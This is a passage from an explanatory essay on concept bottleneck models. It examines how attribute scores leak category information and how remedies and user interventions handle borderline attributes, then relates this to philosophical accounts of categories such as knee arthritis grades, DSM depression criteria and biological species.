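where the sum runs over all species s, P(s | x) is the probability of species s given the photograph x, and v(s) is that species' label for "red wing". An ideal model that recognises the species with certainty gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, however orange the wing is. It gives 0.6 only when it is torn between species with different labels. The score is then a correct probability, but it is also a signal about the species, and it records nothing about the shade of the wing.

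Real scores also depend on a quantity unrelated to any particular attribute. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a standard model computes each logit as

‖w‖ · ‖g(x)‖ · cos θ

where g(x) is here a list of numbers describing the whole image, w is the attribute's list of weights, ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow in space, and θ is the angle between the two arrows. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the attribute. If the cosine is 0.2 and the lengths multiply to 2, the logit is 0.4 and the score is 0.60. If the lengths multiply to 10, the same cosine gives a score of 0.88.

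In the standard model the researchers examined, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Images with longer arrows also tended to get extreme scores on many attributes. A rise from 0.60 to 0.88 is therefore poor evidence that a wing is redder. When the researchers fixed both lengths, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. This suggests that the lengths carried information about the species, but fixing them also squeezed all the scores into a narrow range, which may have made the model harder to train.

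### How 0.61 and 0.68 can name a species

An invented example illustrates leakage. Suppose two species have the same orange-red wings and match in every other listed attribute, and annotators marked "red wing" in 64.5% of the photographs of each. A model trained only to predict the attribute would do best to give both species 0.645. Suppose a jointly trained model instead gives the first species 0.61 and the second 0.68. Both scores round to 1, so the two species have the same hard profile.

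A linear final layer can still separate them by magnifying the difference. If the second species' margin over the first is 100(a − 0.645), where a is the "red wing" score, then the margin is −3.5 for birds of the first species and 3.5 for birds of the second. The logistic function turns these margins into probabilities of 3% and 97% for the second species.

Leaking raises the model's average penalty on the attribute only slightly, from 0.650 to 0.653, but cuts its penalty on the species from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.030. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the two penalties, so leaking lowers the sum unless the attribute has a very large weight.

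A person reading the scores might wrongly conclude that the second species has slightly redder wings. In a different dataset, the gap between 0.61 and 0.68 could reflect a real difference in colour that the binary labels left out. The scores and the final layer's use of them would be the same in both cases, so only a test such as swapping the heads would show where the difference comes from.

In an example from Havasi and colleagues, cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but a model might score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs. The final layer could then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

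### Early evidence

Mahinpei and colleagues described leakage in 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) measured its effect on the knee x-rays by training models with one of the ten attributes at a time and comparing them with a predictor that received the attribute's true value. The typical errors, in grades of arthritis severity, were as follows.

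| Source of the attribute value | Error with one attribute (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| true value | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the score for one attribute predicted the overall grade almost as well as the scores for ten, and far better than that attribute's true value did. The score must therefore have carried information about the grade beyond the one finding it was supposed to describe.

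Scores from independent training also beat the true values for six of the ten attributes, by up to 0.05 of a grade, even though the arthritis grade had no influence on how those models learned their scores. This may be because the predicted scores reflected variation in the x-rays that the coarse labels had rounded away. A small advantage over the true labels therefore doesn't prove that a score is being used as a code for the category. The large gap under joint training is much harder to explain that way. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three schemes that works as intended.

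In 2022, Havasi and colleagues pointed out that users cannot know whether a score is high because the attribute is likely to be present or because the model is encoding other information in it. Correcting the score for "fur" to 1 can even make the prediction worse, because it deletes this hidden information. They recommended hard models, whose final layer accepts only 0s and 1s, as resistant to leakage.

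### Probing soft and hard scores

In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues tested how much information rounding removes from attribute scores. They froze the scores of trained models and fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the species from those scores alone. One probe received the soft scores, and another received the same scores rounded to 0 or 1. The patch-based model learned only the attributes, so it has no species predictions of its own.

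| Training labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class-level | joint bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| class-level | concept embedding | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| class-level | patch-based | – | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| instance-level | joint bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| instance-level | concept embedding | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
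| instance-level | patch-based | – | 25.2% | 21.8% |

With instance-level labels, rounding the scores lowered the probes' accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so the decimals contained information about the species. With class-level labels, rounding lowered accuracy by less than one point for the probes on the first two models and slightly raised it for the probe on the patch-based model.

Hard 0-or-1 scores can still reveal the species because a model that recognises a crow by its outline can output the class-level attribute labels for crows. On average, the concept embedding model's rounded scores differed from the nearest species' list of labels in only 3.9 of the 112 attributes. Choosing the species with the nearest list correctly identified 70.5% of the birds.

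No such list exists for instance-level labels, yet the joint model's rounded scores identified 52.1% of the birds, compared with 37.5% for the best classifier that received the workers' own labels. Borderline attributes may be part of the reason. Although rounding removes small differences between clear cases, it enlarges them at the cut-off. If annotators split evenly over an orange-red wing, a score of 0.49 fits their labels about as well as 0.51, but the first rounds to 0 and the second to 1. A jointly trained model could therefore use such an attribute as a yes-or-no signal for the species with almost no loss of attribute accuracy.

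This does not quite contradict Havasi and colleagues. Their hard models learn the attributes and the final layer separately, using the true labels for both, whereas the audit rounded the scores of models trained with soft scores. Separate training removes the incentive to use the "red wing" score to carry other information that helps predict the species, but it cannot help when the attribute labels depend only on the species.

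Saralajew and colleagues also found species information in scores that were never trained to predict the species. When a model learned only the class-level attributes and could use the whole image for each score, a probe on its soft scores identified the species of 72% of the birds. Restricting each score to a patch 33 pixels wide lowered this to 43%, and patches of 17 and 9 pixels lowered it to 32% and 16%. Smaller patches also made the attribute predictions worse, because a wing pattern may not fit into 9 pixels. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but reduced attribute accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The researchers warn that changing the network may have altered more than the patch size.

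### What the remedies do with an orange-red wing

Researchers have judged remedies for leakage mainly by accuracy and by how well interventions work. The remedies could also be compared by how they handle a borderline case, such as a fully visible orange-red wing that six in ten annotators would call red.

Simple rounding turns the score into 1, so the final layer receives the same value as for a scarlet wing. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues are more careful. The final layer computes an answer for each possible combination of attribute values, and the model averages the answers according to how probable each combination is. If a species has a probability of 0.9 when the wing is red and 0.2 when it is not, the result is

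0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The final layer receives either 1 or 0 for "red wing", never 0.6, so it cannot magnify small differences. For the two invented species with identical wings, it gives each a probability of 50% in both cases, so the average is also 50%. The method's predictions are sensibly cautious, but it treats the orange-red wing exactly like a wing of unknown colour.

Averaging causes a further problem when attributes exclude one another. Suppose the labels allow only one colour per wing, and the model gives this wing 0.5 for "red" and 0.5 for "orange". If the model treats the two as independent, it puts a quarter of the weight on the wing being both colours and a quarter on it being neither. Havasi and colleagues avoid this by predicting the attributes one after another, each based on the earlier ones, so that all the weight can go to "red but not orange" and "orange but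 not red". This matches the labels, though a person might well call the wing both red and orange.

Another group of models replaces the single score with what Knab and colleagues call a distributional activation, a probability distribution over the attribute's possible values. If the only possible values are 0 and 1, the distribution adds nothing for a single attribute, because one probability describes it completely. A distribution over degrees could distinguish a hidden wing from an orange-red one, because it could be spread widely for the first and concentrated around 0.6 for the second.

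One binary label per photograph is not enough to teach a model this difference. Suppose an annotator marks each wing as red with a probability equal to its degree of redness. If the average degree is 0.6, then 60% of the labels will be 1, whether every wing has a degree of 0.6 or 60% of the wings are fully red and the rest are not red at all. The model would need other information, such as graded labels or a record of which body parts are visible.

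With attribute embeddings, the final layer receives several numbers per attribute, 16 in the audit's concept embedding models and 1,792 in all. The numbers for a wing attribute could in principle record that the wing is orange-red, slightly glossy and darker at the tip, but they could also record the shape of the head. With instance-level labels, a probe on the embeddings identified 68.6% of the birds, compared with 52.2% for a probe on the visible scores. A user who sees only "red wing: 0.6" can't see the shade or the other information that affects the prediction.

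Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attack leakage at its source. Standard training requires that the attribute be predictable from its score, but it does not require the score to contain nothing else. They therefore add a penalty on

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

which is the information that the score Zⱼ carries about the image X once the value of attribute Cⱼ is known. Under their assumptions, this amounts to penalising the squared distance between the score and a target fixed by the label. For a binary attribute the target is 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, on a scale like that of logits.

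The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The logits of 0.61 and 0.68 differ by only about 0.3, so with this much noise even the best guess between the two invented species would be right only about 56% of the time. The penalty discourages the model from moving the scores further apart to compensate.

But the penalty treats the shade of a wing as excess information too. If all annotators call both a scarlet wing and an orange-red one "red", the target is 3 for both. If six in ten call the orange-red wing red, the penalty alone is smallest at the average target, 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, which again reflects how the annotators voted. The method can preserve degrees only if they are already in the labels. Almudévar and colleagues allow for this with continuous attributes, where the target is 3 times the labelled value, so a wing labelled 0.6 would have a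 target of 1.8.

### When some leakage is useful

Almudévar and colleagues accept that removing all extra information must lower accuracy if the listed attributes do not determine the category. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that incomplete attribute lists are normal in practice, that some leakage is often necessary for a model to be both accurate and responsive to interventions, and that the evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive. It proposes changing the training objective to encourage what it calls "benign leakage".

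The shade of a wing is a good candidate for benign leakage. If one species has orange-red wings and another has scarlet ones, a score for "red wing" that varies with the shade helps to distinguish them, and a user who looks at the wing can see why. A score that varies with the shape of the head may help just as much, but the user would look for the reason in the wing. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be benign, but add that deciding whether it is requires knowing where the extra information comes from, which total accuracy does not show.

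Havasi and colleagues instead put the missing information in a side channel, a set of extra binary attributes without names. They measure how much the model needs it with a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which divides the information that the named attributes c give about the category y by the information that the attributes and the image x give together. A value of 1 means that the named attributes are enough. The side channel removes the pressure to hide information in "red wing". However, if it ends up recording whether a red wing is scarlet or orange-red, users will see an unnamed attribute switch on instead of a colour they could check.

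*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that graded values are useful, using a system that needs no attribute labels. The system starts with thousands of visual patterns found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each part of an image with a few patterns from a large collection. It then selects the patterns that best reproduce an ordinary network's predictions. In one experiment, the researchers compared binary and continuous scores. The accuracy columns give the difference from the ordinary network in percentage points.

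| Categories | Patterns needed, binary | Patterns needed, continuous | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 varied ImageNet classes | 90 | 34 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 10 dog breeds | 89 | 37 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| 15 machines | 141 | 110 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| 20 animals and machines | 79 | 76 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 102 flowers | 335 | 166 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| 7 skin lesions | 465 | 447 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

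Continuous scores reduced the number of patterns needed on all six datasets, though the reductions for the mixed set and the skin lesions were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy was higher with continuous scores on five of the six. The strength of a pattern evidently provides useful information beyond whether the pattern is present.

That information may not show how far an attribute applies, such as how red an orange-red wing is. The system divides each pattern's strength by a high value from the training images, so 0.6 means 60% of that value. Nobody defined the patterns beforehand, and the experiment did not test whether people would judge a pattern scored 0.6 to be partly present. Stammer and colleagues also note that binary scores can reduce leakage further, so some of the advantage of continuous scores may come from leakage, which other researchers try to remove.

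### Correcting a borderline attribute

Suppose a model gives an orange-red wing a score of 0.2 for "red wing", and a user thinks this is too low and wants to intervene. Havasi and colleagues describe an intervention as setting the probability to 0 or 1, so the user can't enter a value in between.

Choosing a value for a borderline wing is harder when the model passes logits to the final layer. Koh and colleagues entered the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent", neither of which suits a borderline case. One option is the midpoint, but if the two percentiles are 2 and −6, the midpoint is −2, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.12. Another is a logit of 0, which corresponds to 0.5. The median of the training values is a third option, but for a rare attribute it would usually mean "absent".

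Because of leakage, a small difference in the value someone enters can change the prediction. In the invented example with two species, entering 0.6 gives the second species a probability of about 1%, and entering 0.7 gives it more than 99%. Nobody could tell which number is right by looking at an orange-red wing. Entering 1 also selects the second species, although annotators called the wings of both species red equally often. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions, but they describe the general problem. The final layer has learned what the model's own scores indicate, and a value based on the wing itself may not indicate the same thing.

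The averaging method is far less sensitive to the user's number. In the earlier calculation, changing that number from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the species' probability only from 0.62 to 0.69. The number also has a clear meaning if the training labels were instance-level. It should be the share of annotators who would call this wing red, which a user could estimate without doubting what colour the wing is. With class-level labels, the number should be the majority label of the bird's species, which the user cannot look up without already knowing the species.

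Users can sometimes avoid choosing a value for "red wing" by running the final layer twice, once with the lowest value and once with the highest. This resembles the supervaluationist's treatment of vague words, on which a statement is true if it holds wherever one draws the boundary. If the final layer is linear and the same species scores highest both times, it also scores highest at every value in between, because the difference between its score and any other species' score changes linearly. If the final layer is a neural network, a different species could score highest in between. For the two invented species, the final layer predicts the first at 0 and the second at 1, so the prediction depends on how one classifies an orange-red wing.

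## Which categories are defined by their attributes?

When someone corrects an attribute such as "red wing" or "bone spur" in a model, how much the correction should affect the model's classification depends on how the attribute is related to the category. Koh and colleagues recommend bottleneck models for medicine, where tasks are often "normatively defined with respect to a set of standard concepts". In such a task, an accepted standard specifies which attributes decide the category. In their example, bone spurs mark osteoarthritis, a disease in which a joint deteriorates.

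"Marks" could mean that an attribute is constitutive of a category or that it is evidential. An attribute is constitutive if having it, perhaps together with others, is part of what makes something a member of the category. It is evidential if it only makes membership more or less likely. Being unmarried is constitutive of being a bachelor, whereas wearing no wedding ring is evidence of it.

For tasks that have no such standard, Koh and colleagues suggest asking people for useful attributes. They cite a system in which crowdworkers compared pairs of examples and suggested attributes that told them apart, for instance to recognise the artist of a painting. Such attributes are evidence of a category but do not define it. A painting is a Monet because Monet painted it, and a good forger can copy every attribute the crowdworkers noticed.

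### Grading a knee

The 2020 x-ray model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a severity scale that Kellgren and Lawrence introduced in 1957. Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, give the criteria in a form that researchers now often use. The criteria include sclerosis, a hardening of the bone.

| Grade | Joint space | Bone spurs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no narrowing | none | none |
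| 1 | doubtful narrowing | possible | – |
| 2 | possible narrowing | definite | – |
| 3 | definite narrowing | moderate | some sclerosis, possible deformity of the bone ends |
| 4 | marked narrowing | large | severe sclerosis, definite deformity of the bone ends |

Kohn and colleagues point out that Kellgren and Lawrence never specified which features belong to which grade, although the grades look like a set of definitions. Kellgren and Lawrence's paper described each grade in a word, from "none" to "severe", listed the features that count as signs of osteoarthritis, and supplied a set of standard x-rays. A doctor could therefore grade a knee by finding the standard x-ray it most resembled, much as Wittgenstein explains "game" by giving examples.

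Later researchers wrote more exact criteria, but these did not always agree. One text describes grade 2 as definite spurs with minimal narrowing, and another as definite spurs with an unimpaired joint space, so a knee with definite spurs and slight narrowing meets only one of the descriptions. Schiphof, de Klerk and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of different descriptions of the Kellgren and Lawrence classification criteria*, compared five versions on the knee x-rays of 3,071 people. When the cutoff for osteoarthritis was grade 1, more people counted as having it under each of the four alternative versions than under the original. When the cutoff was grade 2 or grade 3, the choice of version made little difference. Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1, so their categories happen to avoid the boundary on which the versions disagreed most.

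Readers who use the same version also disagree. Kohn and colleagues report that studies since 1957 have found agreement between 0.51 and 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One large study of knee patients found only 0.38 with ordinary front-view x-rays. The grade can still have a definition, because two doctors can accept the same definition and disagree about whether a spur is "definite", just as they can disagree about whether a dark grey cat is black.

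A smaller result fits less well with the idea that doctors work out the grade from the findings. In a study that Kohn and colleagues cite, three readers agreed more on the overall grade (0.81) than on the separate findings (0.47 to 0.75). This may be entirely because mistakes about separate findings can partly cancel out when a reader combines them. Alternatively, the readers may have judged each x-ray as a whole, by comparing it with others they remembered.

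The 2020 model's attribute list does not quite match the criteria either. Of its ten findings, four describe spurs, four describe sclerosis and two describe narrowing. None describes deformity of the bone ends, which the table requires for grade 4. The closest finding in the data was attrition, a loss of bone at the joint surface, but Koh and colleagues dropped it because at least 95% of the training x-rays showed none. This may be one reason Margeloiu and colleagues still had a typical error of 0.16 of a grade when they predicted grades from the true values of all ten findings.

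Even perfect criteria would define only the grade, not the disease. Kohn and colleagues describe osteoarthritis as a varied group of conditions involving damage to the cartilage and changes in the bone beneath it. When surgeons looked inside the joint with a camera, the cartilage damage they saw had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.42 with the grade, depending on the angle of the x-ray. If a surgeon finds badly damaged cartilage in a grade 1 knee, the disease is worse than the x-ray suggested, but the knee is still grade 1. Bone spurs therefore help define the grade, but they are only evidence of the disease. Predicting the grade can still be useful in itself, since some insurers want to see it before they approve a knee replacement.

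### All of a list, or enough of it

Taxonomists call criteria monothetic if every member must have every feature on a list, as the classical theory requires. Criteria are polythetic if members need only enough of the list. The philosopher Morton Beckner described such classes in 1959 with three conditions:

- each member has a large but unspecified number of the listed features;
- each feature belongs to a large number of members;
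- no feature belongs to every member.

A class that meets the first two conditions is polythetic, and one that meets all three is fully polythetic. Wittgenstein's games may not even be polythetic, because patience had only one of the four attributes in the earlier table.

If the rows of the Kellgren-Lawrence table are read strictly, each is monothetic, and there are gaps between them. A knee with definite narrowing and no spurs fits no row, but a classifier must still give it a grade. Kohn and colleagues report that critics of the scale have raised this gap as a problem.

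Biologists have written polythetic criteria into official rules. According to *Are Viruses Taxonomic Units?*, the international committee for virus taxonomy defined a virus species in 1991 as a "polythetic class" whose members form a single lineage and share an ecological niche. The committee later changed the definition's balance between shared properties and ancestry.

### Five symptoms out of nine

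Psychiatry has a polythetic rule with exact numbers. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, uses nine symptoms to diagnose major depression, which *Depression sum-scores don’t add up* lists:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a change in weight or appetite
4. insomnia or sleeping too much
5. physical agitation or slowing
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or inappropriate guilt
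8. difficulty in thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A patient must have at least five of these symptoms, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood or loss of interest. *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* adds that the symptoms must have occurred almost every day for two weeks. The manual has other conditions, such as significant distress or impairment, but the symptom rule can be examined separately.

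To count the qualifying combinations, take all those with at least five symptoms and subtract those that consist only of the seven non-core symptoms:

| Symptoms present | All combinations | Without a core symptom | Qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 21 | 105 |
| 6 | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| 7 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| total | 256 | 29 | 227 |

Many of these combinations occur in practice. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* cites a study by Zimmerman and colleagues that found 170 of the 227 in a sample of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients.

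Any two patients who qualify share at least one of the nine symptoms, because each has at least five. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* notes that they may share only one. For example, if one patient has symptoms 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another has 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9, they share only symptom 4. If one cannot sleep and the other sleeps too much, they have no specific symptom in common. Researchers who count such variants separately get far more combinations, from about 1,000 to 16,400 depending on how finely they divide the symptoms.

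The rule resembles the "any three of four" rule that a linear final layer can represent, but the requirement for a core symptom makes it harder. Give each core symptom a weight of w and each of the others a weight of 1, with a threshold T that a qualifying patient must reach. (If unequal weights worked, their averages within the two groups would work too, because the rule treats the members of each group alike.) Three kinds of patient set the limits:

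| Patient | Score | Required |
|---|---|---|
| one core symptom and four others | w + 4 | at least T |
| all seven non-core symptoms | 7 | below T |
| both core symptoms and two others | 2w + 2 | below T |

The patient with one core symptom must outscore the one with seven non-core symptoms, so w must be above 3. The same patient must also outscore the one with two core symptoms and only four symptoms in all, so w must be below 2. No weight meets both requirements. A linear layer that only checked for at least five symptoms would misclassify 29 of the 512 possible combinations. A small network can represent the rule exactly, with one hidden unit that checks for at least five symptoms, another that checks for at least one core symptom, and an output that requires both.

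The committee's rule can be read as a definition or as a written description of a family resemblance. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but not of the kind the classical theory normally allows. No single symptom is necessary, and even the shortest version of the condition using only "and" and "or" would include many alternatives. Patients who meet the condition resemble one another in overlapping ways, as games do in Wittgenstein's example.

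The rule lacks the openness of "these and similar things". Suppose a patient has four of the symptoms and severe anxiety, which is not on the list. Someone who had learned the word "depressed" from examples might think him similar enough to be called depressed, but the rule excludes him, however close the resemblance. The rule also covers combinations of symptoms that nobody has yet seen, which a list of past cases would not. It is therefore a definition, though not a classical one, since the committee built it from overlapping symptoms. Wittgenstein could accept this, because he says that people may draw a boundary for a special purpose.

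The definition fits the diagnosis of depression better than it fits the illness. A patient who begins to sleep better may drop from five symptoms to four, but few psychiatrists would say that the illness had ended that day, and the manual itself has a category for partial remission. Psychiatrists can also argue about whether the list should include anxiety. If the list defined the illness, a different list would define a different illness, yet critics think that a different list could describe the same illness better. As with osteoarthritis, the attributes define the official diagnosis and are evidence of the underlying condition.

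### Three-legged tigers

Bird species existed before anyone listed their attributes, and nobody created them by agreeing on criteria. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in 1970 that a description of how the members of such a natural kind look does not determine what the word for it applies to.

Kripke discussed a dictionary definition of a tiger as a large, four-legged, carnivorous cat, tawny yellow with blackish stripes and a white belly. A tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger, and so is an albino one. Kripke argued that the definition could fail even for normal tigers. If an optical illusion had deceived the explorers who first described tigers, and the animals had always had three legs, we would conclude that tigers have three legs, not that tigers do not exist.

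The description is not sufficient either. Kripke held that an animal that looked exactly like a tiger but turned out to be a reptile would not be a tiger. Putnam also argued that a lemon that stays green is still a lemon and a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. He proposed that speakers pick out a kind through familiar examples, and that a new item belongs to the kind if it shares the underlying nature of those examples, even if speakers know nothing about that nature.

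These arguments rely on judgements about imaginary cases, and people may be less sure about reptile-tigers than about three-legged tigers. But the illusion case also provides a test for other categories. Suppose doctors had graded healthy knees 4 because a faulty x-ray machine added spurs and narrowing to the images. We would conclude that the knees had never been grade 4, not that grade 4 knees had no spurs. By this test, spurs are constitutive of the grade, while stripes are not constitutive of being a tiger.

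Ordinary biology also has examples of animals that lack attributes typical of their species. *Relations and dependencies between morphological characters* describes traits that vary by sex, age and season, including seasonal changes in plumage colour. A black tern loses its black underparts outside the breeding season but is still a black tern. Some male orang-utans develop large cheek pads only after they become dominant. Mimicry causes the opposite problem, because an animal can look like a member of a species it does not belong to.

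### Species as lineages

Putnam's idea of an underlying nature works well for gold, since all gold has the same atomic number. It works less well for tigers, because members of a species also differ genetically, and a cub with a mutation is still the same kind of animal as its mother. Many philosophers of biology therefore hold that a species is a lineage, a branch of the tree of life, and that organisms belong to it by descent. Michael Ghiselin and David Hull developed this view in the 1970s. On their account, an animal on another planet that matched a tiger in every detail but had evolved separately would not be a tiger.

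The official definition of a virus species moved in the same direction. Peterson (2014), in *Defining viral species*, quotes a later version that defines a species as a "monophyletic group" (an ancestor and its descendants) with properties that distinguish it from other species by several criteria. In this version, ancestry unites the group, and the properties are used to tell it apart from others. *Four principles to establish a universal virus taxonomy* states the consequence that similar physical properties, hosts or effects are not enough to put unrelated viruses in the same species.

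Descent alone does not determine where one species ends and another begins. Tigers and lions have common ancestors, so something must explain why the two branches count as separate species. In *Historical Biological Essentialism*, Devitt (2018) accepts that an organism's species membership is partly historical, but argues that the historical part depends on an intrinsic one, which concerns the organism's own properties. If he is right, ancestry is not enough to define a species, but the intrinsic part could still be genetic and need not include a visible attribute such as wing colour.

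Some biologists have given visible traits more importance. In 1983 the ornithologist Joel Cracraft proposed defining a species as the smallest cluster of organisms that is diagnosably distinct from other clusters and has a pattern of ancestry and descent within it. Taxonomists who use this definition may recognise two populations as separate species because their plumage differs. This does not mean that each bird belongs to its species because of its plumage, since an albino chick still belongs to its parents' species.

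### Clusters with a cause

Richard Boyd's account gives attributes a larger role. He held that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. In a bird species, interbreeding, common descent and shared patterns of development help explain why a certain bill goes with a certain wing and song. No property in the cluster is necessary, so members can lack some of them, and it may be unclear whether a particular organism belongs.

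This resembles a polythetic class, except that the only similarities that matter are those the mechanism produces, a restriction that a list of features cannot provide. Richman's objection to family resemblance therefore has less force here. A painted model of a crow shares dozens of visible attributes with real crows, but these similarities don't count because the model did not descend from crows or grow as they do.

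Ereshefsky and Matthen (2005), in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History*, object that Boyd's account concentrates on similarities and so cannot explain stable differences within a species. If the males have red breasts and the females brown ones in every generation, the species maintains that difference as reliably as any similarity. A defender could include the whole pattern, red-breasted males and brown-breasted females, in the cluster. *Relations and dependencies between morphological characters* treats sexual differences this way. But the pattern is a property of the population, and no single photograph can show it. The 112 bird attributes used in bottleneck models also leave out the bird's sex.

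Boyd's account comes closest to making plumage part of what a species is, but even on his account a bird can lack any given colour and still belong to the species, while a lookalike outside the mechanism does not belong. On all these accounts, then, the listed attributes of a photographed bird are evidence of its species but do not make it a member. A list that separated all 200 species perfectly would be excellent evidence, but in the psychologists' terms it would be an identification procedure and not a core.

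### When should a correction change the answer?

If an attribute is constitutive, correcting it must change the category in some cases, though not necessarily many. For example, a diagnosis of depression requires at least five symptoms. If a doctor finds that fatigue was recorded by mistake, a patient with eight recorded symptoms still qualifies, but a patient with exactly five no longer does.

These cases can be counted for the depression rule. The eight symptoms other than fatigue can be present or absent in 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Fatigue changes the diagnosis when exactly four of the eight are present and at least one of the four is a core symptom. Of the 70 ways to choose four symptoms from eight, 15 include no core symptom, so fatigue changes the diagnosis in 55 cases. A core symptom changes the diagnosis in 99 of the 256 combinations of the other eight symptoms. These are the 70 with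 exactly four symptoms present and the 29 with five or more present, none of them core. A final layer that applies the rule correctly must change its answer in all these cases, and in no others, when that symptom is added or removed. A final layer could fail this test and still be accurate on a set of patients who rarely have these combinations.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's small network with a linear final layer, interventions became less effective, although accuracy before any correction was similar. They could not explain this result, which may have a related cause. A weighted sum may let severe sclerosis compensate for missing spurs, whereas the criteria for grade 4 require both. Corrections could then create combinations of findings for which the weights and the criteria give different grades. Their experiment did not test this explanation.

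Correcting an evidential attribute changes how probable a category is, but may not change which category is most probable. Suppose that white underparts are ten times as common in photographs of a rival species as in photographs of black terns, and that the attributes provide independent evidence. If the rest of the bird favours "black tern" by 99 to 1, white underparts reduce the odds to 9.9 to 1, or a probability of about 91%, so a model can take the correction into account and still answer "black tern". If the rest of the bird favours "black tern" by only 3 to 1, the odds fall to 0.3 to 1 and the model should switch to the rival.

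That switch would be reasonable even if the bird were a black tern. The best available answer can be wrong even when every evidential attribute is correct, so an error that remains after all the attributes have been corrected does not show that the final layer is faulty. If the attributes are constitutive and their values are complete and correct, any error must come from the rule itself.

The difference also determines the grounds on which an expert can overrule the model. An ornithologist who put a ring on the bird as a chick in a black tern's nest can reject the model's answer without disputing any of the attributes. A radiologist who accepts the criteria and every finding on an x-ray has no comparable grounds for rejecting the grade. She must change a finding, question the criteria, or say that the patient's disease is worse than the grade suggests.

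A model may use both kinds of attribute together, and the weights in its final layer do not show which is which. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling should help to predict the grade only while the model's predictions of the constitutive findings are uncertain. Once a radiologist has confirmed the spurs, the narrowing and the other constitutive findings, correcting the value for swelling should not change the grade.
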